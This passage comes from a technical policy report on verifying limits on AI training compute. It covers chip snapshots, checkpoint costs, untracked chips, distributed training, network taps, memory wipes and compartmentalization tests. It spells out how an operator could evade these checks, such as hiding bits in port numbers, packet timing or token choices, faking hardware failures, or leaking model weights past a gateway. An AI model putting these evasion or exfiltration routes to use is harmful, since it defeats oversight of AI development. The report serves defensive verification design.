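If the chip resumes training straight after hashing the weights, it still has to copy those weights to the host before they change. It could first copy them within its own memory, which takes about a millisecond for 2 gigabytes, and send that copy to the host in the background. For ordinary checkpoints, Maurya and colleagues instead copy the weights and optimizer state to the host while the chip continues to calculate. This works because neither changes until the software applies the update at the end of the step. At 17 gigabytes a second, copying a 2-gigabyte shard takes 0.12 seconds of a 20-second step. The copy also travels over a different link from most of the training traffic.

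Copying later would not help the prover cheat, because an altered file would not match the logged hash.

Neither method works for the full memory, because a chip has no room for a second 80-gigabyte copy during training and its intermediate results change constantly. A verifier that wants the whole memory must therefore accept the long pauses.

Pausing all the chips at the same moment would also solve the problem. One pause of 1.25 seconds every ten days is negligible, and the company could then remove the duplicate shards, leaving 2 terabytes of weights per snapshot. But the chips would have to agree on a secret moment. A signal from outside would pass through the prover's equipment. If the chips instead shared a secret number that determined the schedule, a prover that extracted it from one chip could predict every snapshot in the cluster. Short runs would also be more likely to go unrecorded.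 A ten-day run would have a 37 per cent chance of leaving no snapshot, whereas with independent timing about 63 per cent of its chips would record one.

As a compromise, the eight chips in each server could pause together. This would cut the number of pauses from 10,000 to 1,250 a day, and the loss from full copies from 14 to 1.8 per cent. The verifier would lose little, since a large run normally uses whole servers. The eight copies need not slow one another down, because each chip can have its own path to the host's memory, as in the four-H100 machine that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested in *GoCkpt*.

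### What developers already achieve

Developers routinely copy weights out of their accelerators because a crash could otherwise destroy weeks of work. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes tests that saved a checkpoint after every step, on up to 16,384 accelerators. If each step took 20 seconds, these checkpoints would be 43,200 times as frequent as Shavit's snapshots. ByteDance's system stalled training for 0.01 to 0.04 seconds per save and reduced training speed by less than 1 per cent. A common method that stops training during the save took 7 to 13 seconds per save and left training at about 40 per cent of its normal speed.

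How much saving slows training depends heavily on the software. *Checkmate* (2025) reports that existing methods, when saving after every step, slowed training by a factor of up to 3.5 in the best case and 9.5 in the worst. It attributes much of the delay to the slow transfer from accelerator to host.

ByteDance's software can send the copies when the links are idle, an advantage that a snapshot recorder lacks if it must act at random moments. Hashing at the random moment and copying later would recover most of this advantage, but the recorder would then have to coordinate with the prover's training software.

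The same research suggests that frequent checkpoints can be in the developer's own interest. Saving too often wastes time on stalls, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after a crash. Zhang and colleagues derive the best interval between saves:

interval = √(2 × stall per save × average time between failures)

They tested this on a model with about a billion weights, in a system that crashed every ten minutes. A method that stalled training for 37 seconds worked best with a save every 472 steps, and the model processed 412 tokens a second. Their fastest method, which stalled training for at most 0.175 seconds, worked best with a save every 32 steps, and the speed rose to 794 tokens a second. According to Salpekar and colleagues, something fails every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. At that failure rate, with stalls of 0.175 seconds, the formula gives an interval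 of 19 seconds between saves, or about one step. Meta can save less often because a failed group of chips fetches the current weights from a healthy one.

The time lost to those failures is a useful comparison for the cost of pauses. At Meta, restarting the whole job took up to ten minutes after each failure, so the cluster would have spent only 44 per cent of its time training. The new method cut the delay to three minutes and raised the share to 80 per cent. A developer working this hard to recover lost time would hardly notice losing 0.05 per cent of it to pauses, but would object to losing 14 per cent.

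Snapshots that crash chips could take up more training time than slow ones. If one snapshot in 1,000 crashed its chip, the company would have ten more failures a day, on top of the 80 or so it already has. At three minutes each, they would take up half an hour, or 2 per cent of the day, about 40 times as long as hashing the weights. Meta's software also treats a chip as failed if it doesn't respond within 60 seconds, so a long wait for the verifier's receipt could trigger a recovery.

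### Repeating parts of the training

The computing needed for checking depends on how many steps the trusted cluster repeats. If the company in the example trains all year, it completes about 1.58 million steps. To reach a snapshot, the cluster starts from the last checkpoint and repeats an average of 50 steps if checkpoints are saved every 100 steps, or 500 if they are saved every 1,000. The table assumes four runs a year of about 90 days each.

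| What the cluster repeats in a year | Share of training compute, checkpoints every 100 steps | Share of training compute, checkpoints every 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The steps leading to one snapshot from each of the 76 inspected chips | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 45 random segments from each run | 1.1% | 11% |
| The steps leading to every snapshot from that year on the inspected chips, about 18 per chip | 4.4% | 44% |
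| 300 random segments from each run | 7.6% | 76% |

One snapshot per chip is enough if the chip worked on the forbidden run all year. If it worked on the run for only a month, a randomly chosen snapshot from its log would probably be harmless, so the verifier would have to check more. The verifier checks random segments to test whether the transcript as a whole is genuine. The sample size of 45 comes from the earlier example, in which 5 per cent of the segments were false. According to Cankaya, 300 checks without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that less than 1 per cent of the records are false.

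Frequent checkpoints are worth the storage cost here. Keeping one every 100 steps instead of every 1,000 adds about $10 million in storage, or 0.25 per cent of the cost of the cluster, but it cuts the compute needed to check every snapshot on the inspected chips from 44 per cent of the training compute to 4.4 per cent.

Cankaya notes that the number of checks needed for a given level of confidence does not depend on how much computing the verifier monitors. Large developers benefit most from this. A one-day run has only 43 segments of 100 steps, so requiring 45 checks per run would mean repeating all of it. The verifier could instead sample from all of a company's runs together, but it would then be less likely to notice a false transcript for any one small run.

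The percentages assume that the trusted cluster is as efficient as the company's own. It would need about 1,100 accelerators to repeat 1.1 per cent of the training in the same time. Cankaya's design for rival states has at least three small clusters with hardware from different suppliers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three repeat the same work and compare results, so the repeated computation would triple to 3.4 per cent of the training.

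Shavit suggests a way to use a smaller trusted cluster. The verifier could ask for additional checkpoints between two it already has, and the prover would recompute them on its own machines. The trusted cluster could then check a few of the short stretches between checkpoints. Shavit also calls for tests that need less computation and establish less, but show when a full repetition is worthwhile. The memorisation tests by Choi and colleagues are one candidate.

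### How much is acceptable

Shavit argues that developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent. Governments could force companies to accept a higher overhead, but the strictest checks between states can make countries less likely to comply. Cankaya wants verification equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. That target is for a system added to existing data centres, but it is a reasonable standard for on-chip logging too.

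The table adds up the costs of an expensive and a cheap version of the example. It counts losing 1 per cent of training time as 1 per cent of the hardware cost.

| Cost | Chip copies its full memory while frozen; verifier checks every snapshot on inspected chips | Chip hashes its weights and copies them later; verifier checks one snapshot per inspected chip |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 14% | 0.05% |
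| Snapshots, kept for a year | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Checkpoints every 100 steps, kept for a year | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Repeating the training in one cluster | 4.4% | 0.24% |
| Inspections, with 76 servers out of use for a week each | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Total | About 20% | About 0.6% |

With three clusters instead of one, the totals rise to 28 and 1.1 per cent. Inspectors' salaries hardly matter, since one inspector who checks 1,000 chips a year would spend less than a month on this company.

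The low-overhead version provides weaker evidence because it relies on the firmware to find the right part of memory and could miss a forbidden run that used each chip only briefly. Checking every snapshot on the inspected chips would raise its total overhead to about 5 per cent with one cluster, which is within Cankaya's upper limit, or 14 per cent with three, which exceeds it.

Security features could add more overhead than all of this. The slowdown of at least 10 per cent that Asad and Grunseid measured for encrypted training would by itself use up Cankaya's whole limit. Logging requires signed firmware and a protected key, but the chips don't have to encrypt all their traffic, so a dedicated design might avoid most of that slowdown. Software that makes training exactly repeatable could add further overhead, though not for developers who already use it.

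## What the logs would not show

A verifier could confirm that every snapshot from the registered accelerators matches a genuine training transcript and still miss a forbidden model. The developer might have trained it on chips without the recorder, or built it in a way that needed no large training run.

### Chips outside the system

No accelerator sold so far logs its weights, so all existing chips would be outside the system when an agreement began. Firmware updates could add logging to some of them. Shavit warns that governments may be unable to upgrade or even find others, but expects older chips to matter less as faster ones replace them. That is true if the limit on training compute rises along with the largest runs. If the limit stays at 10²⁶ operations, 3,170 H100s can still reach it in a year, however many newer chips exist. For hardware that verifiers can't check, Koopmanschap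 and Barten describe a stricter option, in which the owner switches it off and inspectors keep checking that it stays off.

A chip register would limit how many chips could be hidden. If factory records show that 20 million chips exist and owners can account for 19 million, at most one million are hidden. No such register exists yet, but Koopmanschap and Barten make a rough version of the calculation. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, 15.7 million belong to named companies and 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these, which would leave on the order of a million chips with no known owner. A million H100s running at full speed in one cluster would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in little more than a day.

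Most chips without a named owner are probably doing ordinary work. Epoch AI lists small cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses and national laboratories among the "other" owners. Its estimate of how many chips they hold is also very uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated this category by about a million H100-equivalents. Some chips are smuggled, however. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

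Comparing two sets of records for the same goods can reveal missing chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. It also cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI's estimate allows that none of the others may have reached China. With a register, inspectors could make such comparisons routinely and for individual chips. Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, which would also make it harder to write off working chips as scrap.

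Verifiers can also look for hidden data centres, but only large ones are easy to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verifiers can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, which is visible in satellite images. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months at full speed, so even a site near the limit of detection is large enough for a serious violation. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner who deliberately conceals a site could hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

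The parties may also exempt some chips, such as those that run climate models. Exempting 1 per cent of the world's stock would leave out about 200,000 H100-equivalents. If one owner could connect them all, together the chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in six days. An exemption would therefore need to cap the number of chips and limit their connections.

Shavit leaves out consumer hardware because enforcing rules on personal computers would mean policing private citizens. This was fairly safe in 2023 because consumer hardware had slow connections. A gaming card exchanged data at 64 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for an H100. Developers have since made progress in training over slow connections. *Agora* (2026) describes training a language model over the internet on computers that anyone could contribute, where a typical machine spent less time waiting for data than calculating.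 *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) aims to divide training into pieces that suit consumer hardware. If such methods become practical for large models, regulators could follow Shavit's suggestions, which are to look for data centres full of consumer chips, regulate the fast switches that connect them, or attach a processor that keeps the logs.

### Runs spread over many small sites

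Some proposals would require chip clusters to be registered but exempt the smallest. The strictest of these would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines this proposal and estimates what a developer could train within two years by linking smaller clusters over ordinary internet connections.

In the basic method, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. The sites then exchange compressed updates and average them. Rahman estimates the share of the computing that remains after each source of waste and multiplies the shares together. Exchanging updates less often wastes 2 to 10 per cent, and compressing them wastes about 1 per cent. Averaging copies that have drifted apart usually causes the largest loss, between 10 and 85 per cent. Small sites also have little memory,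 so the developer has to train a smaller model on more data than is ideal.

For a run equivalent to 10²⁵ operations in a single data centre, the sites perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, of which 37 per cent are useful. The model is too small for that much training, so it is only as good as one that a single data centre could train with 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Equivalent run in one data centre | Small sites needed | Hardware cost | Compute for an equally good model of the ideal size |
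|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman concludes that such a developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute limit. The last column suggests a smaller threat at the top of the range, where $3.8 billion buys a model worth about a fifth of the nominal compute, but at the low limits the developer loses little. The largest real run that Rahman cites for this type of training used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, so most of the table is extrapolation. The figures also depend on the developer never running out of fresh training data.

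Rahman recommends registering every cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its computing power is below the limit. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them can hold a much larger model without reaching a limit based only on speed. The memory rule would cut the largest model that fits in an unregistered cluster from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A developer would need roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about 50 per cent more. More sites also mean more staff who might report the project and more purchases for investigators to trace. Rahman considers limiting internet speeds and monitoring internet traffic much less promising.

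Registering individual chips, as Shavit proposes, would address the problem more directly. A registered chip logs snapshots whether it sits in a large data centre or a small office, so spreading a run over registered chips does little to hide it. To hide the run, the developer would need unregistered chips, but not many. The 34 sites in the table have 544 chips in total, a tiny fraction of the roughly one million with no known owner.

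### Capability gained outside large runs

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), limits on training compute work only if models trained below the limit stay harmless. But developers can improve a model in several ways with little or no further training. Ansari reports that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training. One of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for training after the initial phase. Random chip inspections could hardly enforce this limit. By Shavit's formula, catching a run of that size would take about 15 million inspections a year, equal to three-quarters of the number of chips in the world.

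Another way is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher" model. The student can be much smaller. In *Ask to Distill* (2026), a student trained on specially generated questions scored about 35 per cent on a coding test, slightly above its teacher's 33.7 per cent. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) finds that distillation helps most when training data is scarce and helps less as the amount of data grows.

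When a model is trained on text written by another model, a count of its training compute can miss most of the compute behind it. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion weights writes a trillion tokens of text, and a student with 8 billion weights trains on them. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training the student takes 4.8 × 10²² operations. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so writing the text takes 8 × 10²³, or 17 times as much. If the teacher was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took another 3.6 × 10²⁵. A verifier that counts only the student's training therefore counts about 1/770 of the total. The rules could require the transcript to name the model that wrote each part of the data, and could add some or all of that model's compute to the student's total.

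The chips that generate training data may also serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between research and serving users. A verifier that took snapshots only from chips declared as used for training would miss about half of such a company's computing.

Snapshots from the serving chips would show whether the weights on them change. During reinforcement learning, the developer keeps sending updated weights to the chips that generate the practice answers, so snapshots taken days apart would differ and wouldn't match any finished model the developer had declared. It is harder to detect a finished model being used as a teacher, because the hash of its weights is the same whether its text goes to users or is used to train another model.

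The verifier would then have to look at the text itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running classifiers on all model inputs and outputs to detect forbidden research. It warns that this would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant chips, since running a model takes relatively few chips. The paper also suggests logging and reviewing the training data. If the student trained on registered chips, inspectors could find the teacher's text in that data.

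A developer can also get better answers from an existing model by letting it compute for longer. This needs no additional training, so a snapshot would contain the same approved weights as before. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing rule based on training compute imposes any duty on a developer for doing this. If the agreement limits what a model can do, the parties have to test the model with as much computing time as its users could afford.

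### Weights stored in an unfamiliar form

A snapshot records numbers but not what they are for. If a program stores its weights in an unusual way, inspectors may be unable to tell which numbers belong to the model. Under Shavit's scheme, however, the prover must explain every snapshot, so an unreadable one counts against the prover. Unusual storage therefore hides a model only if the inspectors accept a false explanation, for example that the numbers belong to an exempt physics simulation.

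The logged program makes such an explanation easier to test, because training has to multiply data by the model's weights and write back updated weights, however they are stored in memory. The log has to cover everything the chip treats as instructions, including instructions the program loads later. Otherwise, inspectors would see a general-purpose program and not know what it had computed.

If the snapshot covers the wrong part of memory, the program can't recover the numbers the chip never recorded. The parties would also have to update their checks as AI technology changed. Scher and Thiergart point out that some verification methods depend heavily on today's language models and how developers train them.

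### Missing and mismatched records

Honest provers will also fail some checks. Disks break, chips produce errors, and engineers forget to record a setting. Each of these can leave the same evidence as cheating.

| What inspectors find | Innocent cause | Violation | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored file for a logged hash | Disk failure | Deleted shard | Backups and storage records |
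| A file that doesn't match its hash | Damaged file | Substituted file | Separate hashes of small pieces, to show how much has changed |
| A re-run that gives different weights | Faulty chip or missing setting | False transcript | Repeats on other hardware and of neighbouring segments |
| A gap in the chip's log | Power failure | Interrupted recording | Repair records and the logs of other chips in the server |

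Cankaya treats a missing or mismatched file as a failed check, but a re-run that gives a different result only as a reason to investigate. This encourages provers to keep good backups without automatically penalizing them for errors in a complicated computation.

Hardware faults are common enough that a company could plausibly blame them for missing logs. Rahman notes that Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. That is about one failure a year for every six chips, although most would not destroy a log.

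The verifier has to investigate every unexplained record, because excusing even a few would greatly weaken the system. In the earlier calculation, 15,400 inspections a year find an average of 2.3 chips from a forbidden run, which gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the prover can make each of those chips look faulty, the chance of detection falls to 67 per cent when the verifier excuses one such case a year, and to 40 per cent when it excuses two. But if one honest chip in 1,000 has an unreadable log, the same inspections will produce about 15 innocent cases a year. An allowance large enough to cover those would almost always let the forbidden run go undetected.

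Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling violations from malfunctions the attribution problem. The checks deter much less if a cheat can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence, and wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms it typically produces.

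They would also need to agree on a procedure for investigating anomalies, with more disclosure at each stage. Cankaya requires it to end reliably in a finding of either error or malice, but leaves the details open. At a minimum, the parties would have to settle:

- how soon the prover must report a fault, since a report made before the verifier selects the chip is more believable than one made afterwards
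- who repeats the check, and on which hardware
- which additional files, chips or buildings the inspectors may examine if the repeat fails
- how long each stage may last, and who decides the outcome
- what happens if the evidence is lost and nobody can establish the cause.

The last point is the hardest, because some faults destroy the evidence that would explain them. The parties could count such cases against the prover, which would punish some honest provers, or they could respond with more inspections and more frequent snapshots for that prover. The procedure must also protect the prover, because, as Cankaya points out, a verifier could rig its equipment to fail, with each failure leaking one bit of secret information. The parties would therefore agree on a maximum number of faults, beyond which they would suspect the equipment itself.

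### Detection after the fact

A log records a violation but does not prevent it. By the time inspectors read the hash and check the transcript, the developer may have finished the model. Shavit acknowledges that the developer can then copy the weights without detection and run them on consumer hardware. Even a model with a trillion weights fits on a portable drive. Penalties don't recover those copies, though they can still deter later developers.

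Shavit proposes catching the run before it ends. The verifier sets the threshold at a fraction of the size it wants to prevent and inspects chips continuously. For example, the parties might fear models trained with 10²⁶ operations and require approval for any run above a quarter of that. Any snapshot taken after an unapproved run passed the quarter mark would then be evidence of a violation. The table gives the number of inspections needed for a 90 per cent chance of finding such a snapshot by the halfway point, assuming a world stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

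| Length of the full run | H100s used | Average time between snapshots on a chip | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3,170 | Ten days | 66,000 |
| One month | 38,000 | Ten days | 196,000 |
| One month | 38,000 | One day | 68,000 |

Catching the year-long run halfway through takes about four times as many inspections as catching it by the end under the original scheme. Fast runs are harder to catch by halfway, because many chips won't have taken an incriminating snapshot by then. Daily snapshots would largely solve this. They would make the pauses ten times as frequent, but if the chip does nothing except hash its weights during each pause, the run in the earlier example would still lose only about 0.5 per cent of its training time.

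The verifier would also have to check the transcripts quickly. In a one-month run, only about two weeks remain after the halfway point, so a dispute over a missing file could outlast the training. Inspectors would need the right to demand a transcript within days, and the agreement might have to require the developer to suspend the run while they checked it. Even then, the developer would still have a half-trained model, and could copy the latest checkpoint and continue training on chips outside the system.

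## Recording the evidence outside the chip

Everything described so far depends on a recorder inside the accelerator. Chips already in use don't have one, and two rival states would both have to trust whoever designed and made it. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 therefore keep the committed records and the random checks but move the recorder off the chip.

Cankaya argues that rival states should not wait for an advanced chip that both of them trust. Researchers have shown how to hide a malicious circuit by changing only the doping of the silicon, the traces of other elements that make transistors work. The layout stays the same, so the layer-by-layer inspections that Baker and colleagues describe could miss the change, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and have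 succeeded only with extremely simple chips. New AI hardware also takes years to arrive, while Cankaya wants a system that owners could install within weeks or months.

### Processors beside the accelerator

The closest place to record the evidence outside the chip is the host processor in the same server, which Shavit would use when an accelerator can't sign a log itself. This wouldn't require redesigning the accelerator, but the prover would still own both processors, and the 2025 attack on Intel and AMD servers extracted keys from this kind of host.

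Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), the design behind Petrie and Aarne's report, instead add a separate security processor to each accelerator and seal both in an enclosure. According to Ansari, the enclosure wipes the processor's secrets if someone breaks in. A prover that opened the case would have no key for signing false records. The verifier also has less to examine, because it must trust only a small, single-purpose processor instead of a whole accelerator.

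The security processor could also support what Ansari calls negative claims, which are proof that a chip did *not* perform certain operations. It would add up the chip's declared work and compare the total with what the chip could have done in that time. The accounting would have to be very precise, because 5 per cent of the capacity of 100,000 H100s is equivalent to 5,000 chips, more than enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year. Ansari describes FlexHEG as still at an early design stage. It reduces the problem of trust but does not remove it, because both states would still need to trust the security processor.

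### Taps on the network

A *network tap* copies the traffic on a cable. It needs no access to the inside of the accelerator, so it works with chips of any make and age. In Cankaya's architecture, the prover first groups its accelerators into units whose only connection to the outside is a monitored optical fibre. Recording then runs all the time:

1. The tap copies everything that crosses the boundary and hashes it in groups of packets, the small pieces in which networks send data. It doesn't interpret the contents.
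2. A passive splitter, made of fused glass fibres, sends the same hashes to the prover and the verifier. Both store them and note when they arrived.
3. The prover computes the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent the verifier nothing else.
4. The prover keeps the traffic itself, or keeps what it needs to reproduce it, and writes a list of which hashes belong to which request or file.

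Checking can happen months later and covers only a random sample:

5. The verifier picks some hashes and sends its challenge into an isolated room in the prover's data centre, over a link that carries signals in one direction only.
6. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the model, and details such as the batch sizes.
7. Computers that each side trusts separately hash the traffic, repeat the computation and compare the result with what left the unit.
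8. The same computers check whether the work was allowed, for instance whether the model was on an approved list.
9. If the computers agree, the verdict goes to both sides over another split fibre.

Much of the design is meant to stop each side from cheating the other. The tap doesn't timestamp its hashes, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry stolen data to the verifier. In step 7, fast accelerators that the verifier may not trust do the heavy computation. They receive only the inputs, not the output that the prover claims, so a compromised accelerator can't fake a match.

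The perimeter can be small when the chips only run finished models, because a unit of a few hundred accelerators can serve a large model without exchanging much data with its neighbours. For training, the verifier has to either draw the perimeter around the whole cluster or tap the internal networks too. Those networks carry so much data that Cankaya expects taps to record only random samples of it.

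### A gateway for a whole data centre

Hashing the traffic doesn't stop a prover from hiding messages in it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a gateway that hashes the traffic and also removes places where messages could be hidden.

Port numbers are one such hiding place. When a data centre opens a connection, its software picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, and that choice can carry almost 15 bits of secret information. At 1,000 connections a second, this adds up to about 160 megabytes a day. The gateway overwrites the port number with a random one and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right program. If either side chose the random number alone, it could hide a message there too, so the gateway combines a committed number from each side,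 as in the random choice of chips to inspect. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message.

The prover, meanwhile, worries that the verifier will work out what was hashed. A chatbot often sends its reply one token at a time, each in a packet with a standard wrapping. If that wrapping is predictable and the model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the verifier can hash all 200,000 possible packets and read the conversation by matching the results to the recorded hashes. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this, because there are far too many possible combinations to try.

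Cankaya and colleagues estimate the load for 100,000 accelerators of the H100's generation, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. With 200 bytes of wrapping per token, 40 gigabytes a second would leave the data centre. Twelve hashing circuits could handle that, and they would take up about 13 per cent of a programmable chip that costs $4,000 or less.

| What each side stores in a year | Amount |
|---|---|
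| Prover: all outgoing traffic | 1,260,000 TB |
| Verifier: one hash per packet | 200,000 TB |
| Verifier: one hash per 100 packets | 2,000 TB |

The prover's share is more than four times the size of a year of full-memory snapshots from 100,000 chips. Cankaya and colleagues put the cost of storing it at €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre, but that covers only bare disks. At $50 per terabyte, the price used earlier for storage with servers and spare copies, it would cost $63 million, or 1.6 per cent of a $4 billion cluster. But nearly all of this data is wrapping, so a prover that stored only the tokens, at about four bytes each, and rebuilt the wrapping when challenged would need a fiftieth of the space.

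Nobody has built the complete gateway, but its parts exist. Ulyssean and Amodo Design have prototyped physical taps for AI clusters, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026). Stock exchanges already use similar taps to record trades for regulators. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, but it would then need to withstand attacks by specialists.

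### How much could still leak out

The security argument is that hidden work is of little use if its results can't leave the building. Whether it holds depends on how much information a prover can slip past the gateway.

The model's own replies are by far the largest leak. If a re-run has to tolerate rounding differences, the prover can sometimes swap one likely token for another and so hide about 0.1 bits per token. Across 200,000 accelerators working at full speed, this adds up to 40 megabits a second. At that rate, the prover could send out a stolen or forbidden model with a trillion two-byte weights in less than five days. The exact re-execution that Cankaya demonstrated for finished models would remove most of this leak, so the case for taps depends heavily on determinism.

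Faked hardware failures can carry much less information. A cluster of that size has about 96 real failures a day. By choosing where in an 8,000-token reply each faked failure occurs, the prover could send about 13 bits per failure, or roughly a kilobit a day at that rate.

The prover might also bypass the gateway with radio signals or by modulating the current in power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold such channels below a few kilobits a second with filters, enclosures and jamming, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, the trillion-weight model would take about 500 years to send. The remaining risk, according to Cankaya and colleagues, is a large hidden computation whose result fits in a few bits, which could be sent almost instantly. The gateway also doesn't limit secret messages hidden in incoming requests.

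### What stays in memory

A snapshot commits the prover to the weights in one chip at one moment, but it gives the verifier no direct evidence about the hours between snapshots. A tap continuously records every byte that crosses the perimeter. It does not record weights that stay inside, so a prover could train a model there for weeks without leaving a trace in the tap's records until something derived from that model came out.

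For declared training, the two kinds of record can serve much the same purpose. If the data enters through a tap and the checkpoints leave through one, the hashes commit the prover to both, and inspectors can rerun the training between two checkpoints. This works only if the rules require the prover to send its checkpoints outside the perimeter, because checkpoints kept on disks inside it would not be hashed.

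*Memory challenges* are one way to find out what a machine holds. The verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and times the answers. A server can read its own working memory in about 100 nanoseconds. Fetching the same data takes at least one or two microseconds from another server, and three or more from a fast disk. A late answer therefore suggests that the data was somewhere else. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's in a data centre, and treats these challenges as an optional addition to taps.

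A *memory wipe* uses the same kind of question to prove that a machine holds nothing else. The prover fills all of its memory with numbers that the verifier can predict, leaving no room for a hidden checkpoint, then answers questions about random locations. Afterwards, the prover reloads only approved weights. The whole system must be full at the same time, or the prover could keep a checkpoint by moving it between disks as each one is wiped.

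Sending the numbers over the network is slow. In Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* (2026), the firm calculates that a rack with 500 terabytes of memory and disks would need two to three hours to receive them at 400 gigabits a second. Its method has the machine generate the numbers from a short seed. The number at location *n* is

L(*n*) = H(*n*, L(*p*₁), …, L(*p*ₖ))

where H is a hash function and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are other locations, whose numbers the machine has to compute first. A cheat could leave a location free and compute its number only when asked, so the chain behind each number must be too long to recompute before the deadline. Amodo Design allowed a millisecond per answer. Its test processor could compute 40,900 hashes in that time, so the firm used chains that would take at least 65,536.

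To build such chains, the machine must compute many intermediate numbers that it then discards. A single structure covering 130 gigabytes would need about 2,000 hashes for every number kept and would take 61 hours. Splitting the memory into small sections, each with its own short chains, greatly reduced this work. From tests on H200 accelerators, Amodo Design estimates 43 minutes for a GB200 compute tray, a server unit in a current Nvidia rack, if it has no disks to wipe.

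Disk write speed is the bottleneck. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second slowed to about 160 once its fast cache was full, and took an hour and 35 minutes to write in full. Writing to all 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system could take more than a day.

These times rule out the proposal to wipe memory every few minutes, at least with this method. A daily wipe that left out the disks would take 3 per cent of a machine's time and a weekly one 0.4 per cent, which an operator might accept if its disks sat outside the perimeter. The wipe also has to be nearly complete. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says this means wiping more than 99.99 per cent of a rack's memory, and expresses doubt that anyone can do so. In a 500-terabyte rack, less than 50 gigabytes could be left unwiped. Amodo Design expects to get the unwiped part of a system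 below one gigabyte by stripping down the operating software, but accelerator drivers also take up space, disks have spare capacity that ordinary programs can't reach, and network switches have their own memory.

### Ruling out training by size

If a data centre is supposed to run only finished models, the verifier may not need to know what the computations were. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes a test based on the size of each task. A workload is *compartmentalized* if it splits into separate tasks, each with a small input, a small output and limited computation, that all start from the same frozen code and weights.

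Answering users fits this description. A request of a million tokens takes up about two megabytes, and the reply depends only on that request and the frozen model. A training step, however, depends on the result of the previous step. For a model with a trillion weights, that result is about 14 terabytes of weights and optimizer state, seven million times the size of the request. This is too big for the prover to pass off as an input. The prover also can't leave it out and recompute it from the frozen weights, because repeating the whole run so far would exceed the limit on computation.

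The test is attractive because it lets the prover keep its code and its users' conversations private. Re-running a sample of tasks is enough to show whether small inputs and limited computation reproduce the recorded outputs. Reuter and colleagues argue that no frontier training run could pass, even with an algorithm designed to do so. The margin is smaller for minor changes to a model. An adapter with 10 million weights has a training state of about 140 megabytes, only 70 times as large as the long request, so the test suits a ban on building new frontier models better than a ban on all fine-tuning.

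A cruder method limits traffic instead of recording it, so it leaves inspectors no traffic record to examine later. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (2026) proposes capping each rack of 72 accelerators at one gigabit a second and sending requests to racks at random, so that racks couldn't easily pass data to each other. The company estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times as many chips or as much time. An AI system produced that estimate, and nobody has yet tested the design. The design gives weaker protection against smaller models and entirely new training methods.

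### Power as a cross-check

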